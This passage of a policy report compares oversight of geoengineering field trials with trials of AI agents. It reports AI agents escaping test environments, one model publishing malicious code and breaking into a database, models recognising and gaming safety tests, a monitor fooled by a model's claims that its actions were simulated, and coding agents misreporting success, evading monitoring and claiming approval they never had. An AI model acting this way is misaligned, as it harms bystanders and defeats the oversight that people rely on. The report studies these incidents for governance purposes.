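5. In the meantime, developing it makes it easier to keep emitting, and no existing institution could control it fairly.

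Governments should therefore rule out development, outdoor experiments and deployment.

Opponents of the agreement mostly accept that nobody should deploy the technology now. Their case against going further looks roughly like this:

1. Warming is dangerous too. The draft text at the climate conference in Antalya in November 2026 acknowledged that peak warming would probably pass 1.5°C within a few years.
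2. Precaution therefore has to weigh the risk of never having the technology against the risk of using it.
3. A small trial can't show that a method is safe, but it can show that the method doesn't work.
4. Someone outside the agreement may develop the technology anyway, and everyone else would then want to know what it does.

On this view, governments should hold off on deployment and allow small trials under supervision. A working paper that the UN Environment Programme published in May 2026 took a similar position. It did not consider SRM a viable response to climate change at present, but called continued research under global oversight prudent.

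The most useful disagreement between the two sides is about small trials. Wolfgang Cramer, an ecologist who co-wrote the article, is right that no small test can reveal the effect on rainfall, but a small test can still rule out a method. Releasing a few kilograms of particles would show whether they clump together and fall out of the sky within weeks. The iron fertilization experiments counted against ocean fertilization in a similar way. Small trials can't prove safety, but the supporters' case for banning them depends mostly on their fifth premise, that research weakens efforts to cut emissions. There is little evidence that it has this effect on the public and none that it does on governments.

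The article's second premise, that precaution is a reason to forbid outdoor experiments, also has a problem. When governments explicitly applied the precautionary approach to geoengineering in a 2010 decision, they exempted small studies. They may have been mistaken about what precaution requires, and international courts have since addressed the question further. Still, the convention's members are the governments whose agreement makes international law, and they have reaffirmed the exemption more than once.

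The argument also turns a moratorium into a permanent ban. Precaution means restricting an activity *until* evidence arrives, but premises 3 and 4 imply that acceptable evidence can never arrive. The supporters would do better to defend a permanent ban openly, because there are respectable reasons for one and doing so would avoid a debate about conditions that nobody can meet.

Their opponents also rely on a weak premise, the fourth. An agreement to prohibit the technology wouldn't bind countries that stayed out, but it would still deny patents and customers to anyone hoping to sell it to members. A flat ban may also be easier to police than an agreement on how much to cool the planet, even if the same governments have to run both.

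Wewerinke-Singh and her colleagues also list four misconceptions behind calls for more research. The most telling is that taking part in the oversight of research can substitute for the power to decide. The Saami Council turned down a dialogue with the SCoPEx team because it saw taking part as no substitute for that power. A supervised trial meets this objection only if the people consulted can refuse the trial.

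The case for non-use is strong when applied to deployment, reasonable for large experiments, and fairly weak for tests that release a few kilograms of material or none.

### State bans in the United States

*The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026) counts 133 bills in 38 US states since 2023 that would prohibit SRM, weather modification or both. Weather modification mostly means cloud seeding, in which operators release silver iodide into clouds to produce more rain or less hail. Western states have seeded clouds for decades.

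Three of these states have enacted bans: Tennessee in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana in 2025. Florida repealed its old licensing system and made certain geoengineering and weather-modification activities a felony, with fines of up to $100,000.

Accounts of what happened in 2026 differ, partly because sources count differently. SRM360's *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US* lists proposals in 37 states as of July 27, 2026, plus the federal government. Hester and Segall count 38 states, which may be because they include bills on weather modification. Their paper is also inconsistent about 2026, giving "over twenty" legislatures with active proposals in one place and 29 in another, and one passage puts Tennessee's ban in the wrong year. "Passed" is ambiguous too, because a bill can pass one chamber and then die in the other. SRM360 puts such bills in a separate category.

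Twenty-nine states considered a ban in 2026, but apparently none enacted one in the first half of the year, as Hester and Segall list none. A later ban is unlikely because most state legislatures finish their regular sessions by early summer, though a few sit all year.

### Chemtrails

Some of the support for the bills comes from believers in the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory, who think the white trails behind aircraft contain toxic chemicals that the government or some hidden group is spraying on them. The trails are mostly ice, which forms when water vapor from the engines freezes. According to Hester and Segall, about one American in ten believes the theory, and anti-vaccination organizations have coordinated some of the campaigns for state bans.

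The theory that spraying is already going on affects what the laws do, as well as who votes for them. A legislator who believes it will want a law that catches the people doing it. Florida's law requires public airports to file monthly reports on aircraft that might carry weather-modification equipment, and the state set up a website where residents can report suspicious activity in the sky. Neither measure would help much with a real experiment, which would probably involve a balloon, a boat or a specially equipped plane.

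Hester and Segall rightly avoid attributing all the support to belief in chemtrails. Many people who have never thought about aircraft trails dislike the idea of somebody altering the weather without asking. The Saami Council, Alameda's councilmembers and the academics behind the Non-Use Agreement all objected to things that researchers had actually proposed. If scientists treat every critic as a conspiracy theorist, they will miss the objections that deserve an answer. Each time a team conceals a test because it fears the public, as the team in Alameda did, it also makes the chemtrail theory a little easier to believe.

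### The Houston proposal for permits

Tracy Hester of the University of Houston and Craig Segall of the University of Edinburgh want states to issue permits instead. They make four complaints about blanket bans:

- Bans catch too much. Five states that have proposed or enacted them (Idaho, North Dakota, Texas, Utah and Wyoming) also have cloud-seeding programs.
- Bans regulate too little, because a state that can only refuse has no way to demand monitoring or a published report.
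- Bans waste money. Wyoming's proposal would have cost half a million dollars a year to "monitor airspace."
- Bans discourage legitimate research.

They add that Florida's ban has produced no documented violations, and that the state received no applications to modify the weather in 68 years. The lack of violations is weaker evidence than they think, because a law that deterred people would also produce none. The 68 years without an application are more relevant, since they suggest there was nobody to deter.

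Their model bill, drafted for Texas, would make it an offense to release more than a set quantity of material into the stratosphere without a permit from the state's environmental agency. An applicant would need liability insurance, a risk assessment and a plan for involving the public. The agency would give 60 days' notice and hold at least one hearing. It could issue the permit only if the risks of the release were substantially smaller than the risks of refusing it. Violations would cost up to $50,000 a day, and a knowing offender could face prison. Each application would go into a public registry.

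This is much better than Florida's law because researchers could find out what is legal and the public would get two months' notice of a large release. The public-interest test would also let the agency consider where the research is leading, which agencies don't do for ordinary environmental permits.

But the bill would have covered almost none of the trials that have caused disputes so far. It applies only to the stratosphere, so it wouldn't have covered the sprayer in Alameda. It also doesn't cover releases below the threshold, which Hester and Segall tie to substantial environmental effects but leave blank for legislators to fill in. SCoPEx's few kilograms would surely have fallen below any threshold legislators chose, as would the balloons of a company that sells cooling by the gram. Hester and Segall say their system would ensure that stratospheric releases "cannot proceed in secret,"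 but a small release would need only a report to NOAA. NOAA can't refuse a release, and GAO estimated in February 2026 that 78% of the initial reports NOAA received contained at least one error.

The threshold is sensibly meant to keep regulators away from harmless science, but it also exempts the trials that people oppose only because of what they may lead to. A state could address this with little added burden by requiring public notice for every outdoor release and a permit only for large ones.

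### Whom the restrictions bind

No law against geoengineering applied to the three canceled university projects. A funder, a launch company and a landlord held them up instead.

Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" and backs them by launching balloons filled with sulfur dioxide. James Temple, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, reported in December 2022 that the company's founder, Luke Iseman, had launched the first two balloons in Mexico that April. Each carried a few grams of the gas and no equipment to monitor what happened to it. Iseman had not asked the Mexican authorities for permission. In January 2023 Mexico announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, and within weeks the company was launching from Nevada.

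In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from Make Sunsets. The agency later said it was reviewing its existing powers, but as of July 2026 Hester and Segall had found no EPA rule specific to SRM. Make Sunsets is still operating. Florida's ban would stop it from launching there, but it can launch from another state, and what it releases could still drift over Florida.

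Stardust, an American-Israeli startup whose founders include former government physicists, is the more serious company. It is developing its own reflective particle and the means to spread it. Politico reported in October 2025 that Stardust had raised $60 million in a round led by the climate investor Lowercarbon Capital, on top of an earlier $15 million. The $75 million total matches the ETC Group's dollar estimate for ARIA's whole program, which critics have called by far the largest commitment by any government.

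Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, told Politico that outdoor experiments could begin in April 2026, at a height of about 18 km. The plane would draw in stratospheric air and expose the particles to it on board, so that nothing escaped. SRM360's tracker still listed the project's status as undisclosed in May 2026, and Stardust does not appear to have announced an outdoor release by early December. The experiments may have been delayed, the company may have run a test inside a plane and seen no need to advertise it, or nothing may have happened.

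| Project | Who could stop it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SPICE | Its public funder | Canceled before any release |
| SCoPEx | The launch company; a committee the team had promised to obey | Canceled before any release |
| University of Washington | The city that owned the pier | Halted after about 20 minutes of spraying |
| Make Sunsets | Nobody, in practice | Left Mexico; still launching from the United States |
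| Stardust | Its investors | $75 million raised; outdoor status undisclosed |

The companies need much less from other people than the universities do. A company with a balloon, a canister and some customers doesn't need a research council, a landlord or a good reputation among scientists. David Keith has come close to saying that SCoPEx shows openness being punished and secrecy rewarded, but two other cases don't fit that explanation. Make Sunsets advertises its launches because they are what it sells, and the Washington team lost its site partly because it was quite secretive.

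Two companies are a small sample, and a few grams of sulfur dioxide are about as harmless as anything in this field. Even so, the informal restraints have so far bound the people most likely to publish their results. A law would bind companies too, but only if it covered small releases and a wide enough area, and three states out of fifty are far too few.

Stardust depends on a government being willing to buy. Yedvab has said that the company would deploy only at a government's request, and it is hard to see who else could pay for cooling the planet. If the countries rich enough to be customers adopted a moratorium on deployment, it might therefore affect Stardust's plans more than any ban on outdoor trials would. Its investors are presumably betting that no such moratorium will come.

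### Pauses in AI development

Most proposals to pause AI have been about development. The best known is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major laboratory announced a pause.

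Despite its title, the letter proposed to pause the training of larger models, not experiments in this report's sense. Companies could still have tested the models they had, so the letter would not have stopped a test like the AI Security Institute's, which ran on finished models. It explicitly encouraged safety research and called on laboratories to use the six months to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit.

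The same institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Its signers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that such AI can be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in." Because it could be lifted once those conditions are met, it is a moratorium on development, although the statement calls it a prohibition. The models that the AI Security Institute tested were good at hacking but were not superintelligent, so the statement would not have applied to them.

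The statement omits safety research, even though a scientific consensus has to rest on evidence. If evidence about weaker models is enough, researchers can gather it during the prohibition. But if only a superintelligent system could show whether superintelligence is controllable, the prohibition has the same defect as the argument for non-use, and no one could ever lift it.

Companies have also promised to limit their own work. In the first version of its safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026. The organizers of a November 2026 statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

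When Anthropic made the promise in 2023, there was already a real argument against pausing alone, since a company that stops while its rivals carry on may lose its influence and change little else. Outsiders learn very little from a commitment that lasts only until keeping it might hurt the company. Even so, the old promise would not have prevented the tests that went wrong. It covered the training and release of Anthropic's models, and a British government body ran the July test. The policy also depended on dangerous-capability tests continuing, because Anthropic needed them to find out whether it should pause.

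In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed that the model had been more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

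This was a decision against deploying one product, and it looks like a stage gate working as intended. It is also the only case here in which a company demonstrably gave something up. But the company shelved the product after the tests, based on their results. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment earlier in the year were also being evaluated and had not been released, so a rule about releases would have applied too late to protect Hugging Face.

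The most ambitious attempt at a halt is a pending lawsuit. On November 12, 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws on unfair business practices, and that they quote the companies' leaders on the dangers. Unlike an open letter or a company's policy, a court order would be binding, but only on the five companies. The AI Security Institute could still test existing models. Whether the companies could continue their own safety tests would depend on the order's wording.

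| Proposal or action | What it restricts | Would it have stopped the AI Security Institute's test? | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training models beyond GPT-4, for at least six months | No | Encouraged |
| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | No | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic's former commitment | Its own training and releases | No | Needed, to decide when to pause |
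| OpenAI's shelving of a model | One release | No | Led to the decision |
| November 2026 lawsuit | Further development at five companies | No | Depends on the order |

Everything in the third column is subject to the qualification that a long enough halt to development would also prevent trials, because there would be nothing to test. If every laboratory had stopped in 2023 and never resumed, the models that misbehaved in 2026 would not exist. But none of these measures deals with trials specifically. Critics of geoengineering have concentrated on outdoor tests, nearly all of which were harmless, while critics of AI have concentrated on training and release, although the break-ins of 2026 happened during evaluations.

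An exemption for safety research would make this gap permanent, because the AI Security Institute's test was itself safety research. The biodiversity convention's exemption is narrower because it depends on how a study is run as well as its purpose. The July test had a specific purpose, comparing two test ranges, and with 122 runs it was small by most measures. It would have failed the other two conditions, because an open internet connection isn't a controlled setting and the institute had assessed the risk when models were weaker.

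Anthropic's three incidents are harder cases because its staff believed that the agents had no internet access, so the tests were nominally in a controlled setting and would have qualified for the exemption. The exemption would have caught the mistake only if someone had been required to check the connection before the runs began.

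## Where the comparison with geoengineering fails

Anyone who takes a rule meant for sea spray and applies it to software is arguing by analogy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), such an argument starts from likenesses that people already accept and infers a further one. The conclusion is never certain, only better or worse supported. For geoengineering and AI agents, the argument goes like this:

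1. Outdoor cooling trials affect bystanders who did not consent, have large implications for their size, involve private actors, and run ahead of the rules.
2. Trials of AI agents share these four features.
3. In geoengineering, each feature caused a problem that a particular practice can reduce.
4. Agents don't differ from sprayers and balloons in any way that would stop the practice from working.

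Agent trials should therefore adopt the same practices.

| Shared feature | Geoengineering example | Agent example | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystanders who did not consent | Alameda's residents | A volunteer whom an agent pressured to accept its code | Ask those affected, or someone who can speak for them |
| Small tests with large implications | Twenty minutes of spray, with an ocean test in the plans | A snack shop run by an agent | Review where the work is leading, and put gates between stages |
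| Private actors | Make Sunsets and Stardust | Most leading AI developers | Bind companies by law, because informal restraints may not hold them |
| Rules that lag | No treaty specific to SRM research | No approval needed for most agent trials | Appoint an independent panel early |

The fourth premise is the weak one. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* points out that two things can share many properties without this supporting the claim that they share another. Supporting that claim requires further premises about how the properties are connected.

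Even the accepted similarities are less exact than the table suggests. In Mongabay's *Geoengineering gains momentum but governance is lacking critics say* (2024), Talati says the biggest problem is that there is no coordinated way to approve small field experiments. Jinnah and Dove dispute the common view that the field is ungoverned and describe many governance initiatives, mostly in the Global North. Both can be right, since a field can have plenty of guidelines but hardly anyone with the authority to approve a trial.

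Specialists in geoengineering have also looked to AI for lessons. *When Governance Lags* (Peterson and Nicholson, 2026) compares SRM with gene editing, carbon removal and AI, and treats the comparisons as orientation rather than prediction, which is about the right aim. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and found that much of the analogies' value didn't depend on a close resemblance. The analogies supplied vocabulary and warnings, and it was also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The five differences below are useful in the same way, provided that each is matched to the lesson it weakens.

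### Agents choose what to do and may notice a test

Salt particles drift and sink in the same way whether or not a scientist is measuring them. An AI agent chooses its next step based on what it has read so far, which may include signs that it is in a test. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI policy goes wrong by borrowing analogies from instruments when AI systems are closer to actors. Whether or not that holds as a general theory, the distinction matters for trials because an agent may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

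Models are good at recognizing tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had almost no such awareness until recently, but came close to American ones within a few months.

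Models often don't mention that they have recognized an evaluation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites testing in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of another model because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

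Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the agent does. The agent may behave worse if it concludes that its surroundings are fake and nobody would get hurt, or better if it concludes that someone is grading its conduct.

Staff at the AI Security Institute ran into both problems after the July 2026 incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. However, Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that its conduct might be under test, and the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. So the researchers can't say how much of the improvement comes from better behavior and how much from better recognition of tests.

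OpenAI found the opposite gap in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), where all six models did worse in safety tests than in similar real work. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed the results substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

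The effect of evaluation awareness may also be changing with each model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it calls very tentative, that added one line to a task saying that the task measured agent behavior. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. Anthropic reports how often its models show this awareness, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company's latest report gives little idea of how much the awareness changes what they do.

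Nobody knows the general size of the bias, or even its direction, and this weakens the lesson about staged testing. Suppose an agent causes a serious event in 1% of the runs it treats as real and in none of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 90% of the runs in a trial, its rate there is 0.1%, and it has a 55% chance of completing 600 runs without an event. In 10,000 runs of ordinary use, all of which it treats as real, it would cause about 100 events. Extra trial runs would only give the team a more precise estimate of the 0.1% rate. Asking businesses for consent could make this worse, since a business that knows it is in a trial may reveal this to the agent in its replies.

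Sensors over a salt plume have many faults, but an agent, unlike a plume, can also mislead the people and software watching it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 break-in, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept asserting in its written reasoning that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

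### Messages and code don't disperse

ARIA can require that an experiment's effects dissipate within 24 hours because sea spray dissipates on its own. An agent's messages, accounts and files remain until someone removes them, and other people can copy them in the meantime. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI systems as endlessly replicable because they are software, and much of what they produce can be copied endlessly too.

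Anthropic reports that in the Mythos 5 break-in, the model signed up with a disposable email provider, opened an account at PyPI (the public store for most Python software), and published three versions of a malicious package. One of the 15 systems that installed it leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Nobody chose those 15 systems, and their number depended on who happened to install the package while it was available.

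The lesson that a trial is safer when it releases less holds less well for AI agents, since a single file may reach nobody or thousands of people. An off switch is also less useful for an agent than for a sprayer, because a software package stays online after the agent that published it shuts down, while spraying has few further effects once it stops.

Still, geoengineering can be harder to undo than an AI agent's actions. Particles in the stratosphere can last for more than a year, and nobody can collect them. A software store can delete a package within minutes of somebody finding it, although copies people have already installed will remain.

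### Agents are already in use

Canceling an outdoor cooling experiment protects people from the technology, at least for now, because nobody is using it at scale. Canceling a trial of AI agents often protects people very little, because agents are already doing real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some agents claimed approval they had never received.

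This weakens the case for a moratorium on trials. A ban on outdoor spraying delays exposure as well as research, but a ban on agent trials would stop the measurement while exposure continued. The worry about lock-in, that research will lead to use, also has less force because agents are already in use. Ordinary use also provides a source of evidence that climate scientists lack. Zhang used sessions that had taken place anyway, and so didn't have to release an agent on anyone.

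However, the agents already in use are particular models with particular permissions and safeguards, and a test may expose people to something different. The evaluations that went wrong in 2026 ran without the usual product filters, and one of Anthropic's involved an internal research model, so refusing those tests would have spared people exposure they didn't otherwise face. Existing exposure also doesn't count as consent to more, just as someone who receives junk email from ten companies hasn't agreed to receive it from another.

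### There are too many runs to review one at a time

Only 14 outdoor cooling experiments are listed over about 18 years, few enough for a panel to study each one. ARIA's committee spent 25 days on the Arctic sea-ice case. There are many more AI agent runs to review. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs, which would take one full-time reviewer about 70 years at an hour per run. In its second search, Anthropic filtered 481 million transcripts down to 9.2 million and had Claude review those.

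An advisory panel could review the riskiest setups in which agents run, rather than approve each run, because there are far fewer setups than runs. All four incidents Anthropic found came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, with an internet connection left open by mistake. Somebody who tested the connection in that partner's setups could have prevented all four without reading any transcripts.

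### A new model can undo an approval

Chalk had the same properties in 2024 as in 2014, so the SCoPEx committee could spend years on one material without its conclusions becoming outdated. AI models change much faster. The table gives the share of runs in which Järviniemi and colleagues saw each model try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
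|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The rate rose with each newer OpenAI model, while at Anthropic it rose sharply with Mythos 5 and then fell. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is the least certain, because in 89% of runs the model's output correctly described its results as fabricated. Mythos 5 also behaved badly in the real incident, taking unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

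The two models with zeros in the table gave different reasons for holding back. Opus 5.5 mostly described the attack as harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, which a more capable successor may be able to overcome. A reviewer who saw only the zeros would have approved both models with equal confidence.

This difference weakens any approval meant to outlast the model it was based on. Keeping the same model doesn't entirely solve the problem. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) calls for monitoring after deployment as well as field tests, because an agent's behavior may shift as its users and surroundings change.

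### Four other precedents

People in other fields have also had to decide whether to let a trial begin. A company that wanted to test an agent that writes to businesses would get different advice under four older systems.

| Precedent | What it would recommend |
|---|---|
| Clinical trial phases | Start with a few willing businesses, and go back to the start for a new model |
| Ethics review of human subjects | Let a board weigh the risks to the people contacted, with the power to refuse |
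| Road permits for self-driving cars | Get a license from a public agency that can suspend it |
| Field trials of genetically modified crops | Keep the agent behind barriers, loosen them gradually, and look for leftovers afterwards |

Drug trials are a better precedent for AI agents than anything in geoengineering, because agents change with each model and a new compound has to start again at phase 1 however well its predecessor did. A new drug typically goes to between 20 and 100 people in phase 1, up to several hundred in phase 2, and as many as 3,000 in phase 3.

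Drug researchers have also learned to space out the first doses. In London in 2006, researchers gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men within about an hour and a half, at 1/500th of a dose that had been safe in monkeys. All six suffered organ failure but survived. British experts then recommended treating one volunteer first and waiting before treating the next. An agent that starts 60 runs at once repeats the London team's mistake. Drug trials are a worse comparison when it comes to consent, because a drug acts mainly on the person who agreed to take it, while agents, like aerosols, affect people who were never asked.

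Ethics boards for research on people have dealt for decades with deception, withdrawal and consent, which matter far more in agent trials than in a test of sea spray. They also handle large numbers of studies, which they sort by risk so that many never go before the full board. Under US federal rules, nobody at a university can approve a covered study that its board has rejected, so the board has more power than ARIA's committee.

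Those rules fit agent experiments less well in the people and risks they cover. They protect people about whom the researchers gather information. The volunteer whom an agent pressured in July might not qualify, because the researchers were studying the agent, not him. Under the rules, boards should also disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. This excludes deployment risk, which geoengineering panels have at least begun to consider.

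California's motor vehicle department issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and putting them into public use. The company Cruise had all three. In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public use and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise denied having withheld video of the dragging from the department, but a year later it admitted giving federal regulators a false report.

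Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so the suspension moved it back a stage without ending its research. Road permits are in some ways a better comparison for AI agents than geoengineering is, because they cover machines that make their own decisions around the public and are already in commercial use. But a car is easier to confine and monitor than an agent. It has a license plate and stays on roads that one state controls, and people notice when it injures someone. An agent can act in a dozen countries in an afternoon without its victims noticing. Geoengineering is the closer comparison on borders, at least, because stratospheric particles also cross them.

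Crop regulators deal with organisms that can reproduce. EU law requires them to proceed step by step, reducing containment and increasing scale only if the earlier steps went well. In the United States, an experimental rice called LL601 escaped containment. Its last field trials were in 2001, and traces of it turned up in the commercial supply in 2006. Bayer, which had bought the developer, agreed in 2011 to pay farmers up to $750 million. Seeds that outlive their trial resemble an agent's stray code more closely than sea spray does. But the short bursts of a cloud-brightening test are closer to an agent's speed than a crop trial is. Inspectors have a whole growing season to visit a field, while the runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours each.

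Together, these systems cover most of what the comparison with geoengineering leaves out. They are probably better guides for an ordinary agent trial, such as one that tests whether an agent can handle a company's correspondence.

### When people dispute whether the technology should exist

None of the four would have done much to address the Saami Council's objection, which was to solar geoengineering itself. Clinical trials are run on the assumption that a drug that works is welcome. Road permits are decided on whether the cars are safe. US ethics boards are instructed not to consider the wider consequences of the research.

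Genetically modified crops are the closest comparison. The Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering's *Governance and Policy Resources* draws on them for lessons about public engagement, but warns that some fields are mainly examples of what not to do. Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban growing a modified crop for reasons such as land use or social and economic effects, even if the crop has passed its safety review. This power applies to cultivation but not to research trials.

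In geoengineering, the people overseeing field trials had to deal with the dispute over whether the technology should exist. SPICE's funder asked the team to describe future uses before a hose went up. ARIA's committee read the mission statements of a project's partners and asked for consent from people far from the test site. Neither handled the dispute perfectly, but both at least had a process for considering it.

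Few people object in principle to an agent that orders snacks, but many object to superintelligence, and some trials bear on that directly, such as a test of whether agents can carry out AI research without human help. For those trials, geoengineering is a better precedent than medicine. A reviewer who followed only medical precedent would count a successful result as good news, even though some of the people affected are worried that the trial will succeed.
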